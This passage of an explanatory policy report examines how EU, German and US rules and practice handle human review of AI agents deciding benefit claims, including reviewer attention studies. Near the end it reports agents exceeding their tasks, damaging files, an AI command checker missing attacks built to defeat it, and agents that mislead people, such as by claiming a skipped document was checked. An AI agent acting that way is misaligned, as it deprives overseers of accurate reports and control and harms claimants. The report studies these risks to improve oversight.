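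Social benefits in Germany come under a different provision, section 31a of Book X of the Social Code. It permits fully automated acts where there is no reason for an official to handle the case individually, and requires the authority to consider relevant facts from the claimant that the automated process would miss. If a claimant wrote that his employer had just cut his hours, the benefits office would have to consider this even if its agent read only payslips. Australian law is more permissive in that it treats a computer's benefit decision as the department head's own.

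### A clerk who nearly always agrees

Suppose the agent recommends an award on each of its 10,000 weekly claims and clerks change 100 of them. This 99% acceptance rate looks similar to the SCHUFA case, in which lenders almost always followed a poor score. Article 22 could therefore apply, even though the office could argue that a person makes every decision.

A high acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether the reviewer is making the decision, since a very accurate agent would also produce one. European data protection regulators ask whether the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the result and considers all the relevant data. A clerk who opens the payslips, checks the calculation and occasionally rejects it is deciding, while one who approves claims in batches of 50 from a screen showing only names and amounts probably isn't, even if their acceptance rates are the same.

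The office could also try to distinguish SCHUFA, but the argument seems weak. That case involved two organisations, and the Court was worried that neither could be made to explain the result. Here a single office runs the agent and decides the claim, so the man knows whom to ask. But the Court's main point was that a decisive automated step can count as the decision even if a person acts afterwards, and this seems to apply equally when that person works for the same organisation. An office with a 99% acceptance rate would be unwise to rely on the clerk's signature without records of what the clerk examined.

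German law could also bind the same office on different grounds. If a clerk approves each award, the act is probably not fully automated, so the special provisions would not apply. But where a law gives officials discretion, they must exercise it, and a court can annul a decision if they don't. A clerk who accepted the agent's refusal of a hardship payment without considering the man's circumstances would have made a legal error, even if the refusal itself was defensible.

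### Does the Act suit agents?

Critics disagree about whether the Act regulates too much or too little. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that it overregulates and that the 2026 amendments are more cosmetic than real, because they delay excessive duties on high-risk systems instead of fixing them. This criticism has some merit for small providers, which have to prepare for requirements whose technical standards mostly don't exist. It is less persuasive for a public authority whose decisions affect whether people can pay their rent. Such an authority should want competent reviewers, usable logs and a working stop procedure anyway, and the exemption already excludes many minor tools.

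The opposite complaint is that the Act focuses on an agent's purpose, when the danger often comes from its access. Like Canada's directive, the Act may not cover an agent that only maintains the benefits office's database. The Commission can reply that it reviews the list every year and can propose additions without a full new law. It can also reply that data protection law already requires the office to keep personal data secure, but neither the review nor that requirement makes a stop button mandatory for this agent.

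The speed of agents also makes oversight difficult. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that reactive oversight, in which a person responds to what the system does, reaches structural limits with agents. An agent may have changed hundreds of addresses before the clerk watching it understands the first mistake. The paper proposes adding anticipatory oversight, in which people shape and limit the agent's conduct in advance. In the benefits office, this could mean blocking payments to an account whose details changed the same day.

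This reading fits the wording of Article 14 fairly well, since the Act requires oversight to be effective but doesn't require a person to watch a screen. It would also shift work to providers. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* argues that if watching alone is ineffective, the provider has to design the agent so that people can set such limits. No court has yet confirmed this interpretation, and a provider could argue that a clear display and a stop button are enough.

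The division between provider and deployer is also harder to apply to an agent that changes after delivery. The supplier may test it with read-only access, and the benefits office may then connect it to the payment system and write new instructions. If these changes amount to a "substantial modification", or give the agent a new high-risk purpose, the office can become the provider. This makes the office responsible for the new risk it created, but it may lack the technical information it needs to meet a provider's duties. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on these changes of role. Until they appear, it would be safer for an office and its supplier to agree in the contract who must reassess the agent each time it gains a tool.

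## United States: extra safeguards for high-impact uses

US federal agencies classify an AI benefits agent by how far a decision rests on its output, so a clerk who really checks each claim can take the agent out of the strictest category. Under the EU's AI Act, a clerk's signature on each award doesn't change the agent's classification. The US test comes from *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies spend money and manage themselves, issued it on 3 April 2025 to replace a memorandum from the Biden administration.

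M-25-21 binds federal agencies but does not cover national security systems, and it exempts the intelligence agencies from its rules on high-impact AI. It has no separate category for agents, although its definition of AI includes fully autonomous systems. GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight* describes a later procurement memorandum that requires AI suppliers to document a model's training, risks and test scores. M-25-21 was still the controlling text in August 2026.

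### What counts as a "principal basis"?

OMB treats AI as high-impact if its output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include civil rights and privacy, access to housing, jobs and government services, health and safety, critical infrastructure, and sensitive government information. OMB does not define "principal basis" further.

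The policy lists 15 kinds of use that it presumes to be high-impact, in areas such as policing, immigration, medicine and federal employment. The entry on benefits covers applying for them, deciding claims, checking continued eligibility, detecting fraud and imposing penalties. An agency can rebut the presumption if an official explains in writing to the agency's chief AI officer why the use doesn't meet the definition. The agency must publish a summary of the reasons, and the chief AI officer can reverse the finding at any time.

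OMB confirms that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight of the decision. But it accepts in a footnote that AI can be part of a process in a listed area without its output being a principal basis for the result. The classification therefore depends heavily on how an agency describes its own procedures.

M-25-21's definition of AI also excludes software that follows only rules written by people, so the memo would not cover Robodebt's averaging program. The Australian standard and the EU's AI Act probably would not cover it either.

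### The minimum practices

Agencies must apply seven practices to a high-impact use. The last column shows how the benefits office, treated here as a federal agency, might apply them.

| Practice | What OMB requires | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Tests before deployment that reflect real conditions, even if the agency has no access to the model's code | Run the agent on old claims with known correct awards |
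| Impact assessment | A record of the purpose, benefits, data, costs and effects on rights; comments from an independent reviewer; a signature accepting the risk | Compare the time saved with the harm from wrongly refused claims |
| Monitoring | Tests and periodic human review, "where feasible", to detect harm and changes in the system or its use | Retest when the supplier updates the model |
| Operator training | Regular training specific to the system | Show clerks which payslips the agent tends to misread |
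| Human oversight | Oversight suited to the use and, "when practicable", a fail-safe against significant harm | Have the payment system block unusual amounts |
| Appeals | Timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate" | Have a clerk reassess the claim from the original documents |
| Feedback | A way for users and the public to comment, where appropriate | Let claimants and landlords report errors |

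Whoever signs the impact assessment comes closest to being a named accountable owner. OMB wants trained officials at the "lowest appropriate level" to accept risks, and encourages agencies to choose people who answer for the programme's results. In Canada, approval moves up to more senior officials as the impact rises. The head of housing claims probably understands the rent benefit better than a deputy secretary, but is less able to refuse a launch date that the deputy secretary wants.

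The independent reviewer can work for the same agency, as long as they did not help develop the system. This requirement is weaker than Canada's outside review. The fail-safe rule is also less definite than the EU's requirement that overseers be able to halt a system, because a payment cap might satisfy OMB even if no clerk could stop the agent.

Claimants have also lost some protections. Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, compares M-25-21 with the earlier memorandum and finds that OMB has dropped requirements for plain-language public notice and for ways to opt out. The rent claimant may be able to appeal if the agent misreads his payslip, but he is less likely to spot the error if he doesn't know that software read the payslip.

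### Pilots, waivers and the duty to stop

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that their high-impact uses met these practices. They must "safely discontinue" any AI function that does not comply. To do this safely, a benefits office needs clerks ready to take over.

Pilots are exempt from these practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. The agency must still apply the practices where practicable and let people opt in or out where possible. OMB sets no maximum size or length. A two-month trial on 200 volunteers' claims would easily count as limited, but an agent that handles all 10,000 claims a week would be hard to call a pilot.

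The chief AI officer can also waive one or more practices for a particular system, but only if following them would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, publish a summary and recertify the waiver every year. The benefits office might seek a waiver if a full independent review would leave thousands of claims unpaid, but it would still have to test the agent and offer appeals.

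### An agent that makes no single decision

OMB's test covers actions as well as decisions, so it suits agents. An agent that never opens a claim can harm the claimant as much as one that rejects it. OMB's discussion of risk also includes decisions that nobody can readily see, such as when AI works in the background or "silently declines to take an action".

The test is harder to apply when an agent takes many small steps. OMB doesn't explain how to divide an agent's work into separate uses or whether to add up their effects. The classifications below are one plausible reading.

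| What the benefits agent does | Is its output a principal basis for something significant? |
|---|---|
| Summarises the payslips for a clerk who also reads the originals | Probably not |
| Summarises them for a clerk who relies on the summary | Yes |
| Moves the claim to the back of the queue | Probably, if the delay could cost the man his flat |
| Reports a payslip as missing, after which other software closes the claim | Yes |
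| Changes his address | Arguable: the change decides no claim but can expose his letters |
| Sets the award and releases the payment | Yes |

If a benefits office lists its AI agent's document reading, correspondence and record updates as three separate uses, it might find each too minor to be high-impact, although together they determine whether a claimant gets paid. Assessing the agent as a whole would be more faithful to OMB's purpose, because OMB presumes that deciding benefit claims is high-impact, but M-25-21 leaves the choice to the agency. The European Commission's draft guidelines explicitly call for assessing an agent as a whole when its linked actions serve one high-risk purpose.

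Canada's and the EU's rules may not cover an agent that only maintains the office's database. OMB's definition could, since deleting records can significantly affect people's access to services. The office could argue that routine maintenance has no such effect and that a mass deletion would be an accident. A test based on what an agent normally does may miss a dangerous credential until something goes wrong.

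### When does a human review count?

In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, tried to settle what "principal basis" means for recruitment. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, OPM director Kupor (2026) concluded that four groups of uses are generally not high-impact: drafting job announcements and related material, supporting the evaluation of applicants, checking files before a job offer, and analysing completed hiring. Kupor consulted OMB but noted that his conclusions are not OMB's official determinations. Agencies still have to assess and document their own uses.

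The memo covers even AI that recommends rejecting applicants or scores them. OMB presumes that such screening is high-impact, but in OPM's view an agency can usually rebut the presumption if an official reviews the whole file and justifies the result from the evidence in it. The question is "functional, not formal", so if officials just ratify the AI's output, or their written reasons only restate it, the use is high-impact regardless of the written procedure. Using a score that nobody can trace to the hiring criteria and the applicant's answers would probably be high-impact too.

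The memo applies only to hiring, but a benefits office could use the same reasoning. If clerks using an agent only approved a summary, the office would owe claimants the seven practices. It would not if the clerks used the same agent but opened the payslips and worked out whether the award was right. European regulators look for a similar kind of genuine review when they decide whether a decision is fully automated.

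If this kind of review took ten minutes per claim, 10,000 claims a week would need about 1,670 hours of work, or more than 40 full-time clerks. The office would save little labour and have a strong incentive to let clerks skim. Will (2026) reported in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* that in October 2026 an Agriculture Department official called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts.

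The reasoning is also somewhat circular. The office is exempt from mandatory monitoring because its clerks review claims independently, but it would need monitoring to discover that they had stopped. OPM partly addresses this by telling agencies to check accuracy through sampling, and its model wording commits them to reconsider the classification if an audit finds that the review isn't working. But the agency does the sampling itself, and nobody outside it has to approve the initial classification.

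### Which logs does an agency have to keep?

A later audit also depends on whether the agent's logs still exist. The National Archives and Records Administration regulates which documents agencies must keep and when they may destroy them. Its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, dated 21 August according to GovExec's *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (2026), explains that using AI does not "in and of itself" create a federal record. Whether material is a record depends on what the agency does with it, such as relying on it for a decision, circulating it or putting it into an official system.

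An audit trail is a log of what someone asked an AI system and what the system returned. It doesn't become a record merely because the system retains it, but it does if, for example, the agency captures it for an investigation into an employee. The National Archives had chatbots in mind, and the five common uses it lists are research, summarising, drafting, revising and transcribing meetings. An employee can ignore a useless answer from a chatbot, which leaves little to document, but an agent may act on the same answer before anyone sees it.

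For the rent claim, the guidance might apply as follows.

| Log entry | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| The agent released a payment | A record, because it documents a transaction that affects the man's rights |
| The agent read his income as $800 | Possibly an "intermediary" record, which the office may destroy once it has created the final document |
| The agent ran a search that nobody used | Probably not a record |

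A reviewer would need the income entry if the payslip actually showed $300. The office has a good argument for keeping it, since agencies must keep enough information to protect the legal and financial rights of the people they affect. But each agency decides what counts as a record, and one that treated the entry as only a working step could delete it before the man appealed. Investigators can turn a log into a record only if it still exists when they ask for it.

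The guidance does not cover security or legal disclosure, where other duties may apply. CyberScoop (2026) reports that OMB has updated its rules on logging significant cyber activity. A security log might record that the agent opened the payment system but not the income figure it used. M-25-21 calls for traceability only "where possible", while the EU will require public authorities to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months.

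### What inventories and audits have found

Most of the public evidence on compliance comes from the agencies' own lists of AI uses. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires most agencies to publish these inventories every year and to report waivers. In the 2025 inventories, Brookings counted 445 high-impact uses, or 12.3% of the total. More than 85% of the entries for deployed high-impact uses lacked some required information about safeguards. This gave the public little reason for confidence, although an empty field doesn't prove that a safeguard is missing, and the inventories came out before the April deadline.

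Agencies responded to the deadline in different ways, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that did not meet the requirements. Veterans Affairs filled in the required information for 90 deployed uses and withdrew four others. NASA said its only high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that monitoring was still in development and the independent review was unfinished. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had not posted updates.

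Some agencies instead reclassified AI uses as not high-impact. The Department of Energy did this with two Microsoft Copilot tools, which freed them from the minimum practices. FedScoop counted 110 uses across government that agencies had judged not to be high-impact, although they were in categories presumed to be. Brookings found 32 uses that had the Biden-era equivalent of the high-impact label in 2024 and lost it in 2025, including nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. In more than half of these cases, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

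Homeland Security published its update in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that the border agency had downgraded a traveller identification tool without giving a reason and erased the safeguards it had previously listed. The immigration enforcement agency moved a licence plate reader back to pilot status, although it had been operational since September 2025. By contrast, the department raised an airport screening tool to high-impact and described its safeguards.

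Waivers seem to be rare. The one that FedScoop described excuses a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review, though the Department of Energy doesn't class the tool as high-impact. Even agencies that find the practices hard to follow may have little reason to seek waivers, because a lower classification removes all seven requirements at once, while a waiver lifts only particular ones and needs renewing every year.

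There are fewer independent audits. Homeland Security's inspector general, its internal watchdog, found that the department had not done enough to show that its AI complied with governance rules, according to Lawfare. In *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, urged agencies to collect and apply lessons from their AI purchases. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the Small Business Administration had not consistently reported its AI uses. These audits concern AI in general, so there is still little direct evidence on whether agencies control their AI agents well.

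### Does the process delay useful tools?

The Trump administration presents M-25-21 as a way to speed up AI adoption. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) promises an end to "unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions", and Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, has blamed bureaucracy and outdated purchasing rules for agencies falling behind (White House, 2025). In *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, Starr, OPM's chief information officer, argues that an employee who tries AI risks being accused of misuse, while the benefits of faster hiring go to others. Many employees therefore do nothing, which Starr says also does harm, because applicants wait an average of 87 days and some take other jobs. The same argument applies to a claimant who falls behind on rent while the office tests its agent.

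Federal technologists interviewed by Brookings identified a risk-averse culture as an obstacle to AI, which supports part of this. But Starr does not estimate how much of the 87 days comes from the high-impact rules, and slow hiring has other causes. Agencies have also had time to prepare. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, points out that they have been working on similar practices since March 2024.

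Anex-Ries told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that a single high-impact category would be easier for agencies than the two it replaced, and he welcomed the clear instructions in OPM's memo. But in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), he objects that a tool can strongly influence an outcome without counting as high-impact, and that the label requires sensible safeguards but doesn't ban anything. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policy, suggests the easier question of whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. Canada's directive already works much like this.

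Friedler's test would be harder to evade, but under M-25-21 it would impose all seven practices on many minor tools, because OMB has only one level of high-impact AI. OMB asks agencies to keep safeguards proportionate to the risk, but a tool that highlights lines in a résumé and an agent that stops rent payments face the same list of duties if they are labeled high-impact, and none of those duties if they are not. This gives agencies a strong reason to dispute the label. Canada's graded levels reduce that incentive, because a modest tool can come under the rules without needing the same approval as a dangerous one.

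## US Department of Agriculture: human review with too few staff

Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable". At a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026, he said the department lacks the resources and contract support for it. According to Will, Rojas wanted AI tools to do the work "and then report back to us".

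Rojas would give agents minimal privileges and a minimal role. He would let them run without a person only if the agency has a good risk management framework, has analysed its networks and has a "demilitarized zone", a buffer between its internal systems and the outside world. Staff could then monitor the networks and tools continuously. In effect, people would move from approving agents' actions ("in the loop") to supervising them ("on the loop"), and the agency would rely on tight limits to contain mistakes.

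Rojas, a security specialist, was speaking at a conference, and his remarks are not department policy. They also concerned AI tools in general, not decisions about benefits. But the staff cuts are well documented. *USDA's Staffing Cuts Detailed* (Clayton, 2025) reports an inspector general's finding that the workforce fell from 110,384 to 90,078 by mid-June 2025. *Under Trump, the Department of Agriculture Has Ditched Conservation and Climate Efforts* (Gustin and Aldhous, 2026) puts the loss for the whole year at 21%. The department's leaders have acknowledged an "imbalance between the work and the workforce", according to Farm Policy News' *Farmers Struggling to Get Services from Depleted USDA Workforce*. None of these figures shows how many employees were checking AI output before the cuts, so they support Rojas's claim only indirectly.

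Other officials at the conference described different approaches. Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection wanted to keep humans in the loop, and compared deploying AI to giving a child a gun, where the adult is responsible for the consequences. The National Institutes of Health is building shared infrastructure to apply its policies, data rules and spending rules to AI. The National Nuclear Security Administration allows only specific models and monitors them continuously. The State Department trains new foreign service officers to use AI. These measures may prevent some errors, but people still have to find the others.

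### What full review costs

In the benefits office, reviewing 10,000 claims a week at six minutes each would take clerks 1,000 hours, or 25 people working 40 hours each. If software flagged a fifth of the claims and clerks reviewed only those, they would need 200 hours, or five people. The EU's future duty to appoint competent overseers would not change the number of hours needed.

Six minutes is realistic for a limited check. The Department of Agriculture funds the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps poor households buy food, but states decide the claims. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes one state where experienced caseworkers needed less than 5 minutes to check a household's income and about 7.5 minutes for a broader check.

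A careful review takes longer. Court staff in Los Angeles spend about four minutes checking each request for a default judgment against more than a dozen legal requirements. A default judgment lets a debt collector win because the debtor has not responded. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases that the court had approved. They found that the court should have refused 4% of them, reduced the amount in 10% and required corrections in 32%. The research assistants who did the audit averaged 14.1 minutes per case. At that pace, the benefits office would need 2,350 hours a week, or almost 59 clerks.

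States have a strong incentive to find a cheaper method. According to U.S. Digital Response's *How states can improve SNAP payment accuracy*, states whose payment errors reach 6% of the SNAP benefits they issue must pay part of the cost of those benefits from October 2027. The national error rate is just under 11%. Code for America's *Reducing Payment Error Rates for SNAP* advises states to review a targeted subset of cases, because reviewing every case "just isn't feasible or sustainable", and to check whether the targeted cases contained errors.

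### What poor flags miss

The value of reviewing a fifth of the claims depends almost entirely on which claims are flagged. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 claims contain an error, and a clerk who reviews a claim with an error notices it 80% of the time.

| Policy | Hours a week | Faulty claims opened | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review every claim | 1,000 | 1,000 | 800 | 200 |
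| Review a fifth, good flags | 200 | 800 | 640 | 360 |
| Review a fifth, poor flags | 200 | 400 | 320 | 680 |
| Review a fifth, flags no better than chance | 200 | 200 | 160 | 840 |

If the flags are good, five clerks who review only flagged claims catch 80% as many errors as 25 clerks who review every claim. With poor flags, the five clerks catch half as many errors as they would with good ones, but the office might not notice. Of the 2,000 claims they opened, 400 would be faulty, which is twice the average rate, so the flags would seem to work. Another 600 faulty claims would be among the 8,000 that nobody opened.

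Some errors leave nothing in the file to flag. If the man claiming help with his rent doesn't mention his second job, his payslips will still match his form. Chohlas-Wood simulated SNAP reviews using the government's quality control data, assuming that AI could flag 80% of the errors visible in a file, such as a mistyped wage, but no unreported income. Of the 27 states and districts with high error rates, flags alone brought 19 below the 6% threshold. A statistical model that ranked whole cases by risk, without pointing to a particular error, brought 25 below it, and combining the model with flags brought 26 below it. Where risk scores alone and the combination both reached the threshold, risk scores alone typically took about seven times as much staff time.

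These savings depend partly on Chohlas-Wood's assumptions. He gave reviewers an 80% chance of correcting a flagged error in five minutes, but a 50% chance when they spent ten minutes searching part of a case for errors. When he raised the 50% to 80%, the cost ratio fell from seven to 2.8. No state has yet shown that AI flags perform this well on real SNAP files.

Flagging can also send clerks the cases in which the agent is most likely to mislead them. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment in which people answered questions on which an AI model had low confidence. Seeing the model's two best answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right. When it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and could have been due to chance. People who saw a wrong answer adopted it more often than not. This pattern did not appear when they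 answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answers. The benefits office could similarly ask a clerk to read the income from the payslip before showing her the agent's figure.

### Do reviewers catch errors?

Keeping a human in the loop is becoming the default safeguard in US policy on government AI, according to *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026). *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021, revised 2022) is an influential criticism of such policies that predates today's agents. Green surveyed 41 policies and argued that people are generally unable to do the oversight the policies expect. He concluded that the policies therefore make faulty algorithms seem acceptable and help agencies and suppliers avoid accountability, which can leave the reviewer as a scapegoat. In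 2025 he also pointed to overseers' tight schedules and heavy caseloads, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2025).

Green proposed that an agency should first justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works, which would mean testing its reviewers as well as its software. The public would then be able to review the agency's case, and the agency would need democratic approval before using the algorithm.

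Later evidence on reviewers is more mixed. In *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) asked participants to judge teachers' performance using a prediction that contradicted other evidence. Some were told the prediction came from an algorithm, others from a human expert. In three experiments, including one with 1,345 Dutch civil servants, the researchers found no automation bias, meaning that participants did not defer to the algorithm more than to the expert. They could still have deferred too much to both. The civil servants took part shortly after a scandal over a discriminatory algorithm used for childcare benefits, which may have made them more careful.

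People can also reject correct advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the US public followed incorrect advice in 9.0% of trials, and cadets at the West Point military academy did so in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. These rates are shares of all trials, including those with correct advice, so they don't measure the proportion of the machine's errors that people caught.

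In the experiment closest to the benefits office, wrong chatbot suggestions misled caseworkers, who also often rejected correct ones. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, gave 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations 45 difficult questions about SNAP. Without help, they answered 49% correctly. Suggestions from a chatbot that was right at least 96% of the time raised this by 27 percentage points. But a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two-thirds on the easier questions, which caseworkers answered best unaided. On the harder questions, caseworkers whose chatbot was always right still scored only 65%, because they often rejected its answers. These caseworkers help people apply for several programmes and don't decide claims, so specialist clerks might do better.

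The way software presents its advice makes a large difference to how accurately people decide. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested two kinds of AI assistance for people choosing which law applied to illegal online content. When the AI was wrong, participants chose correctly in 74% of trials with "evaluative" assistance, which is meant to help people weigh the options, and in 46% with a conventional explanation. Worledge and colleagues built an assistant for court review that linked each recommendation to highlighted passages in the case file. In a test with 66 law students, those using it were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster on the average requirement. The students had more time than court staff, so the benefit in a busy court could be larger or smaller.

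### What happens when people approve one action after another

Reviewing an agent often means answering a long series of prompts instead of considering one recommendation. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of its requests for permission to act but reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting work.

Most actions are probably safe, so a test with planted errors is stronger evidence than the approval rate. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked it. The share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the artificial environment, which may have made them less careful than they would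 be at work. Anthropic also used the results to promote an automated alternative. The decline over a session is still a concern for a benefits office, since a clerk who spends six minutes on each claim reaches her fiftieth after five hours.

People did better in a shorter test with clearer prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. Participants who decided on every action approved 40% of those seven. One group set rules in advance, mostly telling the agent to ask first, but then approved 67% of the excessive actions it asked about. Some approvals may not have been lapses of attention, because actions such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight could seem helpful.

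Uninformative approval prompts make human review harder. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the command's effect clear; some cases involved both. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) says users are "essentially guessing" when prompts give no context.

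*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) recommends that approval prompts show whether an action can be undone. A clerk would have little basis for judging "Allow payment tool to run?" but might stop at "Pay $1,900 to an account added yesterday. The office cannot recall this payment after 5 p.m."

### Five ways to ration attention

**Requiring approval only for irreversible actions** works well when such actions are rare. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), only 0.8% of nearly a million agent actions appeared irreversible, according to an AI model that classified them. But almost half of those actions came from software development. In the benefits office, every successful claim ends in a payment the office can't reliably recover, so the rule could still require thousands of approvals a week.

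The office could reduce this number by holding payments until evening, so that clerks can cancel them during the day. It could then require approval only for large payments and payments to new accounts. It should also treat a refusal as hard to reverse, since a correction may come too late to save the man's tenancy.

A random sample can reveal errors that no flag would find. SNAP reviewers check a random sample of cases every month, and they interview the household and collect new evidence, so they can discover an undeclared job. Colorado samples about 100 active cases and 70 denied or closed ones each month, and reviewing them takes three months, according to Prime Health Innovation Summit's *SNAP Benefits* (2025). In that time, the benefits agent would process about 130,000 claims.

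A quicker check of 150 unflagged claims a week would take 15 hours. Under the earlier assumptions, four weeks of samples would contain about 15 faulty claims if the flags were good and 45 if they were poor. The office could notice this difference even if clerks missed a fifth of the errors. But sampling mainly measures how common the errors are, because clerks correct only those they find in the sample.

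The office can measure how often clerks miss errors in the claims they open by adding invented claims with known mistakes, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands. Sampling and approval rates don't measure this. If clerks caught 20 out of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate would probably be between 28% and 54%, and the office would know that human approval was a weak safeguard.

The evidence supports using planted errors to measure attention. It is less certain that they improve it, since clerks may learn to recognise the invented claims, especially if the mistakes are cruder than real ones. Software must keep the invented claims out of the payment system. If managers use the results to punish individual clerks, staff may flag everything to protect themselves, which would make claimants wait longer.

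In Anthropic's experiment, a second AI that checked commands blocked 89% of the dangerous ones, and its performance did not decline over a session. Human testers blocked only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the AI checker allowed, so adding a tired human reviewer would have raised the catch rate by less than one percentage point.

The result applies to commands that were clearly dangerous, whereas a wrong benefit award may look ordinary. As the programmer Simon Willison points out, the checker still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. It initially missed 12% of the attacks that the AI safety company Apollo Research designed to defeat it, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

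Checkers also make mistakes. Yan built a separate classifier to enforce users' rules, and it failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. If a checker in the benefits office wrongly stopped 4% of 9,000 correct claims, clerks would need 36 hours a week to release them. An AI checker may also repeat the errors of the system it checks, for example by misreading the same blurred payslip if both use the same model. A fixed-rule program that recalculates the award from the confirmed income would check the arithmetic more independently.

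**Human on the loop.** Experienced users of Claude Code seem to prefer this arrangement. According to Anthropic, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which suggests that many of them still pay attention. But people most often said they interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections, and some said the agent was slow. The interruption rate therefore doesn't show how often they prevented harm.

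A programmer usually watches work they understand and have asked for. At 10,000 claims in a 40-hour week, a clerk watching the benefits agent would see a new claim about every 14 seconds. She could not assess each one, but she could watch totals and notice that refusals had doubled since Monday. Similarly, Rojas's network monitoring can detect an agent connecting to a system it shouldn't use, but it could miss one that misreads a payslip and pays the wrong amount, because that agent may use only the systems it is allowed to use.

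### Spending 200 hours

No single method catches every kind of error, so an office with five reviewers would do better to divide their time among several. The example below uses invented numbers and assumes that each claim takes six minutes to review.

| Claims that clerks open | Number a week | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and cuts to existing awards | 900 | 90 |
| Large payments and payments to new accounts | 500 | 50 |
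| Other claims that the checker stops | 400 | 40 |
| Random sample of the rest | 150 | 15 |
| Invented claims with planted errors | 50 | 5 |
| Total | 2,000 | 200 |

Under this plan, clerks spend most of their time on decisions that could do serious harm, whether or not the software flags them as suspicious. Sampling and planted errors take a tenth of the time and let the office check whether the rest of the plan is working. If the random sample turns up many errors, the office should change its flags. If clerks miss most of the planted errors, it should give them fewer claims, clearer prompts or more breaks.

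With only two reviewers, the office would have 80 hours of review time a week, too little to check even the refusals and cuts. It could shorten each check to a couple of minutes, but the clerks would probably then approve claims without reading them properly. The safer choice is to let the agent decide fewer claims. The rest would wait for a clerk, and some claimants would fall behind on their rent. But managers and ministers would see the delay and could hire more clerks, whereas rushed reviews would hide the shortage from them.

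## Six cyber security agencies: giving agents the least access they need

An office with too few clerks to check what an agent does can still limit what the agent is able to do. Six national cyber security agencies explain how in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA (2026), announced it on 1 May with the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the US National Security Agency, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Their non-binding advice deals mainly with agents built on large language models and groups the risks into five kinds.

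| Kind of risk | What goes wrong | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than its task needs, or someone steals its identity | The agent can open every claimant's record in order to process one claim |
| Design and configuration | The set-up is weak, for example because software checks permissions only at start-up | The agent can still change a man's address after his claim has closed |
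| Behaviour | The agent takes an unintended shortcut, misleads people or obeys an attacker | The agent reports that it has checked a document it skipped |
| Structural | A fault spreads through connected agents and tools | A document reader fails, one agent invents an income, and the next one pays on it |
| Accountability | Nobody can work out which step caused an error | Three logs each show a valid step, and none shows where the wrong income came from |

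Only privilege risk is directly about access, but an agent's access largely determines how much damage the other four risks can do. For example, an agent that makes up an income figure does less harm if it can't make payments.

### A ceiling or a starting point?

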